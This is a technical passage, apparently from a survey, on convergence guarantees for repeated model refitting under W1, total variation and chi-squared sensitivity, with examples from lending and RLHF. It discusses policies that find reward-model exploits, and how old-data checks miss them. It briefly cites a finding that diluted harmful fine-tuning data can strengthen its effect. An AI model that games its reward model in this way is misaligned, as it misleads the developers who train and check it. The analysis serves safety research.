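An exploit is often in such a place. A small edit can turn an ordinary answer into one that the reward model badly overrates, so the correction the reward model needs changes abruptly over a few words. This problem is separate from the earlier example with a threshold at ½, where the data themselves jumped and no finite sensitivity existed. An optimizer that finds an exploit can cause both problems at once.

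Even for logistic regression, it is easy to underestimate β, the bound on how fast the gradient changes with the data. Perdomo and colleagues take β to be 2 in the credit model, but this leaves out the effect of x on the predicted probability. Including that effect gives a bound of 1 + ‖x‖‖θ‖/4 when the outcome is held fixed, which grows with both the features and the weights. β is therefore finite only if both stay bounded, including for applicants unlike any the bank has seen.

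### Refitting against a Wasserstein adversary

One reply is to prepare each refit for data that nobody has observed yet. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, replace each observed data point ξ with the point ζ that maximizes

ℓ(ζ; θ) − λ‖ζ − ξ‖².

An imagined adversary moves each data point to maximize the loss minus a penalty of λ times the squared distance moved. The bank then fits the next model to the moved points. Since the penalty depends only on distance, the adversary can move data to places where no data lay before. An adversary limited by the KL divergence from the observed sample can only reweight points already in it.

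Wang and colleagues prove that this loop also converges, but their theorem still assumes W1-sensitivity, strong convexity and gradients that change at a limited rate with the data. It also requires a bounded set of possible data points and a λ large enough to make the adversary's problem strongly concave, so that it has a single peak. They let λ vary with θ. For a constant λ, their contraction factor simplifies to

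(β/γ) × (2λε + β)/(2λ − c),

where c is the greatest upward curvature of the loss as the data point moves. As λ grows, the adversary weakens and the factor approaches the ordinary εβ/γ. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.5 and c = 0, the factor is 0.5 + 1/(2λ), so the guarantee requires λ > 1. Unless the loss is concave in the data, the robust loop has a larger factor than ordinary refitting, and its theorem therefore covers fewer cases.

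The concavity condition also prevents the adversary from finding a distant exploit. Suppose the loss is flat around an observed point ξ and rises steeply some way off. The loss and the distance penalty both have zero slope at ζ = ξ, and the adversary's strongly concave objective has only one peak, so its best choice is to stay at ξ. More generally, the adversary moves a point by at most the slope of the loss at that point divided by 2λ − c. The method therefore extrapolates from slopes at the observed data and misses any rise that those slopes do not reveal. A lower λ would let the adversary jump to the exploit, but its best choice could then change abruptly with θ, and the proof would fail.

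The experiments do not test this case. They use the credit data again, with the same linear response and logistic loss. Robust refitting settled within 20 rounds for ε up to 100. After applicants responded, it was more accurate than ordinary refitting whenever ε was above zero. A version based on KL divergence also beat ordinary refitting at those values, so the ability to move data into new regions may not explain the gain.

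### When only part of the data responds

Another reply is that many real populations respond only in part. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data from the mixture

(1 − α)D(θ) + αP,

where P is a distribution that the model does not affect. The share α is the same whichever model the bank deploys, so moving from θ to θ′ requires moving only the other 1 − α of the mass. The contraction factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ, and the condition on sensitivity weakens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). The one-dimensional loop with ε = 1.5 ran 8, 12, 18, 27. If half the data come instead from a fixed distribution with mean zero, the factor is 0.75 and the loop runs 8, 6, 4.5, 3.375.

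The benefit depends on P staying fixed. If P changes from round to round, the stable model changes too, and refitting has to track it. In simulations based on 30,000 credit-card customers' records, Lee and Zrnic found that a larger unresponsive share reduced the cumulative excess loss relative to the stable models when P was fixed, but increased it when P changed at random.

Partial response can make up for a moderately steep loss. In the example with the unseen region, H = 200 gives a factor of 2, and any α above 0.5 brings it below 1. With H = 10,000 the factor is 100, and α would have to exceed 0.99. We would need to know H to choose α, but we can't determine H from the old data. If the gradient jumps between nearby points, β is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for any α below 1.

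In RLHF, the current policy writes all the new answers, so α is zero unless developers add comparisons from other sources. They could include a fixed set of comparisons between the base policy's answers in every training set. The loop would then be more likely to converge, but the reward model would be fitted to the mixture, so errors on the answers people actually receive would count for less.

Lee and Zrnic relax some of the conditions. They require strong convexity only for the average loss under each distribution that can arise, not at every data point. They still require smoothness in the data everywhere, including in regions no deployment has reached. They call their conditions on the loss and the distribution map "fairly restrictive" and leave relaxing them as an open question.

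## The case for total variation

The W1 theorem requires a limit on how steeply the loss gradient rises between old and new data, which can't be determined from the old data. Total variation (TV) avoids this requirement. It counts all the probability that a new deployment moves, however short the distance. A TV bound on the change in average loss therefore needs only a limit on the range of the loss, even if the loss jumps abruptly within that range.

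### What a bounded loss buys

Suppose a model's loss lies between a and b on every data point. Pair each outcome from the new distribution P with one from the old distribution Q so that the two differ as rarely as possible, which is with probability TV(P, Q). When they agree, the loss is the same, and when they differ, it changes by at most b − a. Hence

|average loss under P − average loss under Q| ≤ (b − a) × TV(P, Q).

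The constant cannot be smaller, because the two sides are equal when the loss is b wherever P gives more probability than Q and a everywhere else.

Li and Wai prove a version with 2ℓ_max in place of b − a, where ℓ_max is the largest absolute value of the loss:

|Σ ℓ(z)(p(z) − q(z))| ≤ ℓ_max Σ |p(z) − q(z)| = 2ℓ_max × TV(P, Q).

For a loss between 0 and 1, this bound is twice as large as necessary, because subtracting ½ from the loss halves ℓ_max without changing the difference between the averages. A penalty on large parameters also shifts the loss by the same amount at every data point, so it doesn't affect the bound.

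The pairing argument also works in the convergence proof for repeated refitting. Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and, for any fixed model, the gradients at two data points differ by at most Γ. Each refit then multiplies the distance between two models by at most Γε/γ, where ε is now the TV-sensitivity. In the earlier example, the correct prediction was 0 in the old region and H in the unseen one, and raising θ by 1 moved 1% of the outputs. So ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and Γ = H, and the bound is 0.01H, which equals the true factor. The bound no longer depends on the ground distance between the regions.

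We still need to know H, but we can sometimes cap it by design. If people rate answers from 0 to 10, H can't exceed 10, and the factor is at most 0.1. Such a cap does little to limit steepness, since a one-word edit can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

### Training with non-convex losses

Neural networks need a theorem without strong convexity. Li and Wai give the first one for stochastic gradient training on smooth losses that may be non-convex. In the procedure they study, called greedy deployment, the developer deploys the model, draws one data point Z from D(θₜ), takes one gradient step of size η and deploys again:

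θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(Z; θₜ).

The theorem guarantees δ-stationarity, which is a weaker condition than performative stability. A model is δ-stationary if the average gradient of its loss, taken over the data the model produces, has squared length at most δ. When δ = 0, no small change to the model would lower its loss on those data to first order, but a quite different model might still fit them better.

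The result holds under either of two pairs of conditions:

| | W1 version | TV version |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution map | W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ | TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ |
| Loss | Changes by at most L₀ per unit of change in the data | Absolute value at most ℓ_max |
| Change in a fixed model's average loss | At most L₀ε‖θ − θ′‖ | At most 2ℓ_maxε‖θ − θ′‖ |

Write C for L₀ in the first version and 2ℓ_max in the second. The rest of the proof is the same for both. A gradient step lowers the average loss on the current data, but deploying the new model shifts the data, which can raise the loss by up to Cε times the length of the step. With noisy gradients the steps never become short relative to η, even at a stationary point, so the shifts keep undoing some of the progress. If the noise has standard deviation at most σ and η = 1/√T, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen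 step is at most

(a term that shrinks like 1/√T) + 4Cε(σ + Cε).

The second term remains however long training runs. With a loss between −1 and 1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, it is about 0.08. With exact gradients (σ = 0) it is 0.0016, because the error then grows with ε² instead of ε. Taking many steps between deployments, called lazy deployment, also lowers the guaranteed error, in the limit to 0.0064 in the same example, but the proof then also requires bounded gradients.

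*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise term by periodically computing the gradient over the whole population and using it to correct the single-sample gradients. The remaining error is of order ε² + ε⁴, and the vanishing term shrinks like 1/T. The paper states sensitivity only in W1, which suits its setting of a fixed population whose members may all change their data slightly.

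Li and Wai's theorem sets no limit on ε, whereas ordinary refitting can diverge when ε is too large. The results are compatible because the diverging loops use squared error, which has no upper bound on its value or its slope. But a bounded loss can also make stationarity easy to achieve. The sigmoid loss, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, is nearly flat for extreme predictions, so the gradient may be close to zero even when the model's parameters grow without limit.

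The experiments provide little evidence about the TV version, because both move a finite set of points, which violates the TV condition. The second also uses cross-entropy, which is unbounded. In the first, Li and Wai trained a linear classifier with sigmoid loss for a million steps on 800 points that shift with the model. The squared gradient fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level when the shifts were stronger, as the theorem predicts. Test accuracy hardly changed. In the second, a small neural network classified 4,601 emails while simulated spammers adjusted their messages. Greedy deployment came close to a stationary point at all three shift strengths, with little difference between them.

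### Prediction sets and the threshold at L = 1

TV has a more direct justification when the quantity of interest is the probability of an event. Mahrous and Di Pietro study conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of answers guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It scores how unusual each possible answer is under the model, finds the threshold that about 90% of scores on held-out data fall below, and includes every answer that scores below it. The guarantee holds only if future data resemble the held-out data.

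Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer, so it changes by at most the TV distance between the two distributions. If the TV-sensitivity is L and the developer calibrates on a model within ε of the stable one, coverage at the stable point is at least 90% minus Lε. TV bounds the change in the probability of every event, but coverage depends on only one, that the score stays below the level. Bounds like those of Xu and colleagues, which combine W1 with a cap on the density of scores, can limit the change in that event's probability even when TV is close to 1.

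Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L ≥ 1, no method can guarantee coverage at the stable point for every L-sensitive loop unless it sometimes returns the set of all possible answers. Their proof uses an outcome of 0 or 1 and a model θ that predicts the probability of a 1. In one environment, the true probability is θ + e, capped at 1 − e. In the other, it is θ − e, but never below e. Refitting pushes θ up to 1 − e in the first and down to e in the second. If e is a small fraction of 1/n, n samples aren't enough to reliably tell the two environments apart. Yet at the stable points, the outcome is almost always 1 in the first and almost always 0 in the second, so any set that leaves out one answer fails in one of them.

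Below the threshold, the same amplification is finite. If the probability of a 1 is a + Lθ in one environment and a + δ + Lθ in the other, the stable models are a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), which differ by δ/(1 − L). With n samples, we can't detect a δ much smaller than 1/√n, so the error in coverage can be of order 1/((1 − L)√n). To keep this error fixed as L increases, the sample size must grow like 1/(1 − L)². The sample must then be 4 times as large for L = 0.5 as for L = 0, and 100 times as large for L = 0.9.

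These worst cases involve feedback that reinforces itself. If a higher prediction lowers the probability with a slope of −1.5, L is 1.5, but a disturbance of δ moves the stable model by only δ/2.5. Plain refitting would overshoot the stable point, but the point is still easy to locate.

The matching upper bound has a gap. Mahrous and Di Pietro assume TV-sensitivity L, but they take the result that refitting contracts by a factor of Lβ/γ from a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that requires W1-sensitivity. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's own simulation model, the outcome is normal with mean a + Lθ and variance 1, so L is the W1-sensitivity, and the TV-sensitivity is L/√(2π), or about 0.4L. If the slope L is 1.2, the TV-sensitivity is 0.48. With squared error β = γ, so the stated factor is 0.48, but each refit actually multiplies the distance from the stable model by 1.2. Using the bound Γ on gradient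 differences would close the gap, but Γ is infinite in this model. For outcomes of 0 and 1 with squared error, Γ = γ and the factor is L, as Mahrous and Di Pietro state.

The simulations therefore test the slope of the mean. For slopes up to 0.7, the sample needed to bring excess miscoverage below 0.02 was about 107/(1 − L)² + 97, close to the predicted pattern. On credit data, sets calibrated on records that predate applicants' responses had coverage well below 90%. Refitting and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage near 90% but widened the intervals.

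### The lending example

In the lending example, L is at most λB = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, where λ is the effect of a loan on the probability of default and B is the highest density of credit scores. If the bank's threshold is within 0.05 of the stable one, its 90% sets keep at least 88% coverage at the stable point. By the formula, the bank needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many samples as usual. TV suits this case well because a small change in the model greatly affects a few people.

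Mahrous and Di Pietro treat λB = 1 as the point where guarantees become impossible, but where that point falls depends on the units. With λ = 0.5 and B = 2, L is 1. If the bank measures the same scores from 0 to 100, the density falls by a factor of 100 and L becomes 0.01, although the loop hasn't changed. In the proofs θ is a predicted probability, so each refit moves θ by the same amount as the outcome's probability has moved. For a lending threshold, we would also need to know how far a refit moves the threshold.

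The cap on the density is also essential. If 5% of applicants have exactly the same score, moving the threshold past that score changes TV by at least 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, however small the move, so no finite L exists.

### When everyone moves slightly

Mahrous and Di Pietro's second example has no such cap. As in the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, people weigh a better score (θ·x′) against a quadratic penalty for changing their features (c‖x′ − x‖²). Everyone therefore moves by θ/(2c), and changing the model by d shifts everyone by a further d/(2c). Mahrous and Di Pietro infer that the distribution map is TV-sensitive with constant 1/(2c), the rate of this response. That rate bounds W1-sensitivity, as in the credit simulation, but not TV-sensitivity, which also depends on how spread out the population is.

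Take a single feature with c = 1, so that the claimed constant is 0.5, and change the model by 0.02. Everyone moves by 0.01:

| Population before the shift | W1 | TV | TV-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 20 |
| All at one point | 0.01 | 1 | Infinite |

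In the third row, the paper's rule gives 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1, but the true TV-sensitivity is about 20. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) proves general bounds for this case. If two normal distributions have equal variance and their means are r standard deviations apart, with r at most 1, the TV between them is between r/5 and r/2.

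A condition on the density repairs the inference. If the feature has density g, a shift by s gives

TV = ½ ∫ |g(x) − g(x − s)| dx ≤ ½Vs,

where V is the total amount by which g rises and falls along the line. For a density with a single peak, V is twice the peak's height. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 has a peak of about 39.9, so the bound is 0.40, close to the true 0.38. *Wasserstein and total variation distance between marginals of Lévy processes* (2017) proves a related result for two distributions after adding the same independent noise to both, when the density of the noise has finite V.

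Even when a density is bounded, a small W1 distance doesn't guarantee a small TV distance. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1, which never exceeds 2. Its W1 distance from the uniform distribution is 1/(2πn), which goes to zero as n grows, but its TV distance stays at about 0.32 because the ripples get narrower without getting lower.

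The example also assumes that people care about the size of their score θ·x′. If they care only about being accepted, even a smooth population can develop a point mass. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff is 0.5, and people will move up to 0.1 to be accepted. The 10% of people between 0.4 and 0.5 all move to exactly 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.501 moves this cluster there, so TV is at least 0.1, although W1 is only about 0.0002. TV stays at least 0.1 however small the increase in the cutoff, so TV-sensitivity is infinite.

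### Saturation and rare exploits

Total variation (TV) reaches its maximum of 1 whether the new policy adds a harmless greeting to every answer or replaces every answer with an exploit, provided the old policy never produced those outputs. Once the two distributions have separate supports, moving the new one further away doesn't change TV, and the bound on average loss adds nothing to the fact that losses lie between a and b.

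A bound on total variation quickly becomes uninformative when the distribution map is steep. If two reward models in RLHF differ by at most δ on every answer, the odds of any event under the exact maximizer differ by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β), so its probability differs by at most δ/(2β). This bound has the advantage of holding however rare an exploit was under the base policy. But with Wolf and colleagues' β of 0.0001, the constant 1/(2β) is 5,000, so the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative once the reward models differ by 0.0002.

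TV is also small for a shift to a rare exploit, however harmful the exploit is. Shift A, which moves 1% of the probability to an exploit, has a TV of 0.01, a hundredth of the value for the greeting. For a system that gives a million answers a day, a limit of 0.01 between the old policy and the new one allows 10,000 exploits a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on the range b − a, which may have no known limit. A bounded loss satisfies the theorem's condition, but only because it counts all losses beyond the cap as equal. Li and Wai chose the sigmoid loss to make their classifier robust to outliers, which here would include a rare, very harmful exploit.

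A small share of harmful data can also matter in training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that diluting harmful fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen its effect.

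## The case for chi-squared divergence

The convergence proofs for W1 and total variation (TV) require a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which excludes neural networks. Li and Wai dropped the convexity requirement, but their theorem guarantees only a small average gradient. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, by Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, proves that repeatedly refitting a network can make its predictions nearly stop changing. But the proof requires sensitivity to be bounded in chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is infinite when one deployment produces outputs that another cannot.

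### Measuring models by their predictions

People react to a model's predictions, not to its parameters. If we swap two hidden units of a neural network, the parameters change but every prediction stays the same, so the data should stay the same too. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore write the distribution map as D(f), where f(x) is the model's prediction for features x. This also helps with convexity, because the squared error ½(f(x) − y)² is a parabola in f(x) but a complicated function of a network's weights.

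Let p be the density of the base distribution, which describes the data before any deployment, and let p_f be the density after deploying f. The squared distance between two models, ‖f − f′‖², is the average of (f(x) − f′(x))² over the base distribution. Write ‖f − f′‖²_h for the same average over data from D(h). The theorem has four assumptions:

- For every pair of models, χ²(D(f′)‖D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².
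- For any models f, f′ and h, ‖f − f′‖² ≤ C‖f − f′‖²_h. This is the bounded norm ratio. It holds if no deployment makes any kind of data point more than C times rarer than it was.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is never larger than M.

If the available predictors form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also available, each refit multiplies the distance between two models by at most √(Cε)·M/γ. Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set. The conference version of *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* omitted this condition, and an erratum points to a corrected version. In the corrected version, the factor for networks is twice as large, the loss must be squared error, and refitting only brings the predictions into a neighbourhood whose size depends on how well the network can approximate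 the best predictor.

### Where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality enters

Let a be the model refit on data from D(f), and b the model refit on data from D(f′). Let u(x) = a(x) − b(x), and let s(z) be the derivative of the loss at b's prediction for data point z.

**Two best fits.** Since a is the best fit to D(f), moving from a towards b cannot lower the average loss there. Together with strong convexity, this gives

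γ‖u‖²_f ≤ −(average of s·u under D(f)).

Since b is the best fit to D(f′), the average of s·u under D(f′) is at least zero, and we can add it to the right-hand side:

γ‖u‖²_f ≤ Σ s(z)u(x)(p_f′(z) − p_f(z)).

**From densities to χ².** The derivative s is at most M in size. Multiplying and dividing by √p_f gives

γ‖u‖²_f ≤ M Σ |u|√p_f × |p_f′ − p_f|/√p_f.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. The first sum of squares is ‖u‖²_f and the second is χ²(D(f′)‖D(f)). Dividing by ‖u‖_f and using the sensitivity bound, we get

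‖u‖_f ≤ (M/γ)√χ² ≤ (√ε·M/γ)‖f − f′‖.

The left-hand side measures distance on data from D(f), and the right-hand side measures it on base data. The bounded norm ratio gives ‖u‖ ≤ √C‖u‖_f, which converts the left-hand side to the base distribution and makes the full factor √(Cε)·M/γ.

TV would not work in the middle step. We would have to replace |u| with its largest value B, which gives γ‖u‖²_f ≤ 2MB × TV. If TV is proportional to the distance between the old models, this limits only the square of the distance between the new ones. With all constants equal to 1, the bound allows two models 0.0001 apart to have refits 0.01 apart, so it does not prove contraction near a stable model.

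### A cycle with a small W1-sensitivity

Mofakhami and colleagues also show that W1 cannot replace χ² in their theorem. In their counterexample, the model predicts sx/ε, where s = tanh θ + 2 lies between 1 and 3. The base data are spread evenly between 0 and 3ε, but deploying the model puts all the data at x = εs. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 15/4, whatever the outcome.

On data at εs, a new model s′ predicts s′ × s, so the refit solves s′ × s = 15/4. If tanh θ = −1/2, then s = 1.5 and the refit is 2.5, which means tanh θ = 1/2. The next refit is 1.5 again, because 1.5 × 2.5 = 15/4, so the two models alternate forever. A stable model exists at s = √3.75 ≈ 1.94, but refitting reaches it only if it starts there.

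With ε = 0.01, the data jump between 0.015 and 0.025, a W1 distance of only 0.01. C is 3 and M is 5.25γ. Using the W1-sensitivity in the formula √(Cε)·M/γ gives about 0.91, which would wrongly imply convergence.

This is consistent with the W1 theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, which also limits how fast the gradient changes with the data. The predictor's slope in x is s/ε, or 150 and 250 for the two models, so the constant β grows like 1/ε and cancels the small sensitivity. At the stable model, the gradient changes by 3.75γ/ε per unit of x and the curvature in s is 3.75γ, so the contraction factor there is exactly 1 for every ε.

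If we record x/ε instead of x, the model predicts s times the feature, the data sit at s, and the W1-sensitivity in s is 1, but the loop is the same. In the W1 theorem, β also changes with the units, which offsets the change in sensitivity. Mofakhami and colleagues' assumptions about the loss concern only how it depends on the prediction, so they can't offset a change in the units of x. Their theorem therefore needs a divergence that doesn't depend on those units, such as χ².

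χ² is infinite between two different point masses, which excludes the cycle. The condition is milder when the data are spread out. If a normal distribution with standard deviation σ moves by d, χ² is exp(d²/σ²) − 1, which is small when d is well below σ but about 8,100 when d = 3σ.

### Resample-if-rejected

As a response that meets the conditions, Mofakhami and colleagues propose a procedure called resample-if-rejected. They have in mind a social media platform that rejects a post, after which the author rewords it and submits it again. For loans, draw an applicant from the base distribution and reject them with probability f(x) + δ, where the predicted risk f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − δ. If the bank rejects the applicant, draw a replacement from the base distribution and keep it whatever the model predicts. The resulting density is

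p_f(x) = p(x) × (1 − f(x) − δ + R),

where R is the overall rejection rate. Both f(x) + δ and R lie between δ and 1, so the bracket lies between δ and 2 − δ. Even if δ is close to zero, no type of applicant can become more than twice as common as in the base distribution. An exploit with a base probability of 10⁻¹² stays below 2 × 10⁻¹² however often the bank refits. This response never creates an unseen region, so it can't show what happens when one appears.

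The density bounds give C = 1/δ, and the paper derives ε = 1/δ. With squared error and outcomes coded as 0 and 1 − δ, γ is 1 and M is 1 − δ. The factor is therefore (1 − δ)/δ, or twice that for networks:

| δ | Density relative to the base | Factor, convex set of predictors | Factor, networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
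| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The guarantee for networks requires δ > 2/3. δ is also the chance that the bank rejects the applicants it considers safest, so the guarantee applies only to a bank that rejects more than two thirds of them. The model then has little influence on the data, since the TV distance from the base distribution is at most (1 − δ)/4, which is 0.025 when δ = 0.9.

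The procedure changes how often each type of applicant appears, but not how likely each type is to default. Under squared error, the best prediction for x is the average outcome at x, which is the same in every round. A network flexible enough to fit that average would settle after one refit, whatever the value of δ. The theorem matters for predictors too limited to fit every type of applicant, because the best compromise between types then depends on how common each one is.

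The experiment uses the same Kaggle credit data as Perdomo and colleagues, and a two-layer network with six hidden units. Rejected applicants keep their default label and most of their features, but the easily changed ones, such as the number of open credit lines, are replaced with values from another record chosen at random. Mofakhami and colleagues tried δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Refitting converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts, and also did so with larger networks. The theorem makes no prediction for 0.1 and 0.4, so the experiment does not test how sharp the threshold is.

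The simulation also departs from the theory. The proof assumes a fixed relation between features and outcomes, but if the swapped features help predict default, swapping them while keeping the label changes that relation. The proof also assumes that these features are independent of the rest. If they are not, a swap can create combinations that no original applicant had. Nobody has observed real applicants responding in this way. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that most experiments in this field add an invented response to an existing dataset, because real responses are slow and a developer sees only the shift caused by the model it deployed.

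### What an infinite divergence means for a guarantee

When an optimizer finds an exploit that the old policy could never produce, no finite ε satisfies the χ² condition. The condition covers both orders of each pair, so it also fails if a new policy stops producing an old output altogether.

The distance between reward models makes the condition stricter still. Suppose two reward models agree on every answer except an exploit, where their scores differ by 1. If the exploit's base probability is zero, the distance between the models is zero, and the condition requires them to produce identical data. If the base probability is 10⁻¹², the squared distance is 10⁻¹². If optimization against one of the models then produces shift A, in which the exploit's probability rises to 1%, χ² is 10⁸ and ε must be at least 10²⁰.

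A defender can reply that the condition is right to fail, because the old data no longer support any guarantee. For any quantity h, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|average of h under P − average of h under Q| ≤ √χ²(P‖Q) × (standard deviation of h under Q).

This bound needs no limit on h in rarely visited regions. In shift A, if the loss is H on the exploit and zero elsewhere, its standard deviation under the old policy is 10⁻⁶H. Multiplying this by √χ², which is 10⁴, gives a bound of 0.01H, equal to the actual rise in average loss. If the exploit's old probability is zero, the standard deviation is zero for every H, so no finite multiple of it can bound the rise. A finite bound then requires a constraint from outside the old data, such as a cap on the loss or on its steepness.

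Critics can answer that developers often have such a limit, and that the loop may then be safe even though χ² is infinite. In the earlier example where the correct prediction in the unseen region is H, the TV argument proves that refitting settles if the rating scale caps H at 10. But χ² is infinite between the stable model (θ = 0) and every other model.

To make χ² finite here, developers could keep a share q₀ of outputs in the unseen region at all times. With H = 10, the χ² theorem gives a factor of about 0.1/√q₀, which is below 1 only if q₀ is at least slightly above 1%. If the region contains an exploit, the policy would have to produce it in more than 1% of outputs for developers to prove convergence, even though the loop converges without this precaution.

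An infinite χ² also doesn't measure how serious the problem is. It is infinite both when H is 0.1 and refitting converges, and when H is 200 and refitting diverges. It is infinite even for the harmless one-word greeting.

The defence is therefore right about what old data can establish, but refitting may still succeed when χ² is infinite. An estimate from old data can also miss the problem. If we estimate χ² in shift A by averaging (p/q − 1)² over 2,000 old answers, the sample will almost certainly not include the exploit. Every other answer has become 1% rarer, so the estimate would then be 0.0001, while the true value is 10⁸.

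Answers sampled from the new policy do reveal it, because about 20 of 2,000 would be exploits, each with a density ratio of about 10¹⁰. Developers of language models can calculate the probability of each answer under both policies, so they can run this check before release. But the check would flag the greeting as well as the exploit, and someone would have to judge which is harmful.

### Attempts to relax the condition

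Mofakhami and colleagues call their assumption on the distribution map a price they pay for weaker assumptions on the loss, and leave open how far others can loosen it. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, measure the difference between predictions on deployed data instead of base data:

χ²(D(f′)‖D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²_f.

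The constant C then drops out, and the factor becomes √ε·M/γ. This is never worse than the earlier guarantee, because the old assumptions imply the new one with Cε in place of ε. But it improves the guarantee little for exploits. In the example with two reward models, the condition must hold whichever one is f. An ε of about 1 is enough when f is the reward model that leads to the exploit, but ε must still be 10²⁰ when f is the other one.

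Khorsandi and colleagues state that, for resample-if-rejected, ε can be (1/δ)(1 + (1 − δ)/(2√δ)) instead of 1/δ². This claim is false, and the error in their proof is that it treats a distance as if it were its square. Suppose δ = 0.55 and a model predicts the highest risk for 1% of applicants and zero for everyone else. Lowering the prediction for that 1% very slightly makes χ² about 3.2 times the squared distance, but the limit from their formula is only 2.4. The older value, 1/δ² ≈ 3.3, covers this case.

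They also propose pooling data from several deployments, and prove that averaging the last two allows √ε·M/γ to be as large as 1.155 when C is close to 1. In the credit simulation with δ = 0.55, averaged over 500 runs, pooling the last two nearly halved the change in loss caused by each deployment, particularly in early rounds. Pooling more gave a smaller further reduction. Plain refitting ended near the same stable point even though its factor for networks is 1.64, so the network bound is not sharp.

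Pooling also keeps an exploit in the training data once a policy has produced it. The χ² divergence of the new distribution from an equal mixture of new and old never exceeds 1. This bound does not meet the convergence theorem's requirement that the χ² divergence between the deployments themselves be finite.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, removes the limit on density ratios. Deployment may make any features more or less common by any factor, provided every deployment has the same support as a fixed reference distribution. Suppose the average outcome at x is s(x) + b·f(x), where s(x) is a stable signal that the model does not affect and b is the strength of the feedback. Refitting with squared error and a penalty r·f(x)² gives

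next f(x) = (s(x) + b·f(x))/(1 + r).

The formula doesn't include the frequency of x because frequency multiplies the whole loss at x by a positive number, which doesn't change the best prediction there. Refitting converges if |b| < 1 + r. With b = 3 and r = 5, each refit halves the distance to the limit s(x)/3. The penalty changes the size of the predictions but preserves their ranking by the stable signal.

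An exploit's probability can therefore rise from 10⁻¹² to 1% without affecting this proof. But if its old probability is zero, the old data don't constrain the prediction there. Even when the old probability is positive, the proof assumes unlimited data and a predictor that can fit each x separately.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output. If a share λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the fresh data by λ. With λ = 0.9, the gap falls to a tenth after 22 rounds, and an exploit that is absent from the fresh data becomes rarer at the same rate. This assumes the model is trained only to imitate its data. If developers also optimize it against a proxy between rounds, the exploit can become common again.

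Requiring common support still restricts the distribution map, and an optimizer can violate this requirement by finding a new exploit. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) allows any distribution map, including discontinuous ones, but it requires a convex loss, and its goal is stability for a random mixture of models instead of a single model.

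## Guarantees that use no distance between distributions

The proofs for W1, TV and χ² use the distance between two data distributions to limit how much the next refit can change. Two lines of work don't use such a distance. Zhong, Liu and Liu measure a shift only by its effect on the model's prediction errors. Farina and Perdomo set no limit on the shift and guarantee stability for a random mixture of models instead of a single model.

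### Sensitivity measured by prediction errors

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, study a classifier known as a support vector machine. Each data point has features x and a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of θ·φ(x). The function φ turns the features into a longer list of numbers, which lets the model draw curved boundaries between the classes. The margin, y θ·φ(x), is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. Fitting the model means minimizing

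½‖θ‖² + C × the average of max(0, 1 − margin).

Only points with a margin below 1 add to the average. A small C gives these errors little weight compared with the penalty on large parameters.

Let a and b be the refits after deploying θ and θ′, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points from a to b. Let S(θ) be the average of y u·φ(x) over data from D(θ), where points with a margin of 1 or more under b count as zero. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models,

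|S(θ) − S(θ′)| ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Each refit then multiplies the distance between two models by at most εC, so refitting converges if εC < 1. The proof resembles the W1 proof until it compares the gradient at b under the two distributions. Here that gradient is b minus C times the average of yφ(x) over the points with a margin below 1. Along u, the two gradients therefore differ by exactly C times the difference in S. Perdomo and colleagues derive a limit on the difference between gradients from W1 and the smoothness of the loss, whereas Zhong and colleagues assume the limit.

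Their condition covers cases that the W1 theorem excludes, since the gradient of this loss jumps where the margin equals 1. It also requires no more than TV does when φ comes from the radial basis function kernel, a common choice that gives every φ(x) a length of 1. S is then an average of values between −1 and 1, so ε is at most twice the TV-sensitivity.

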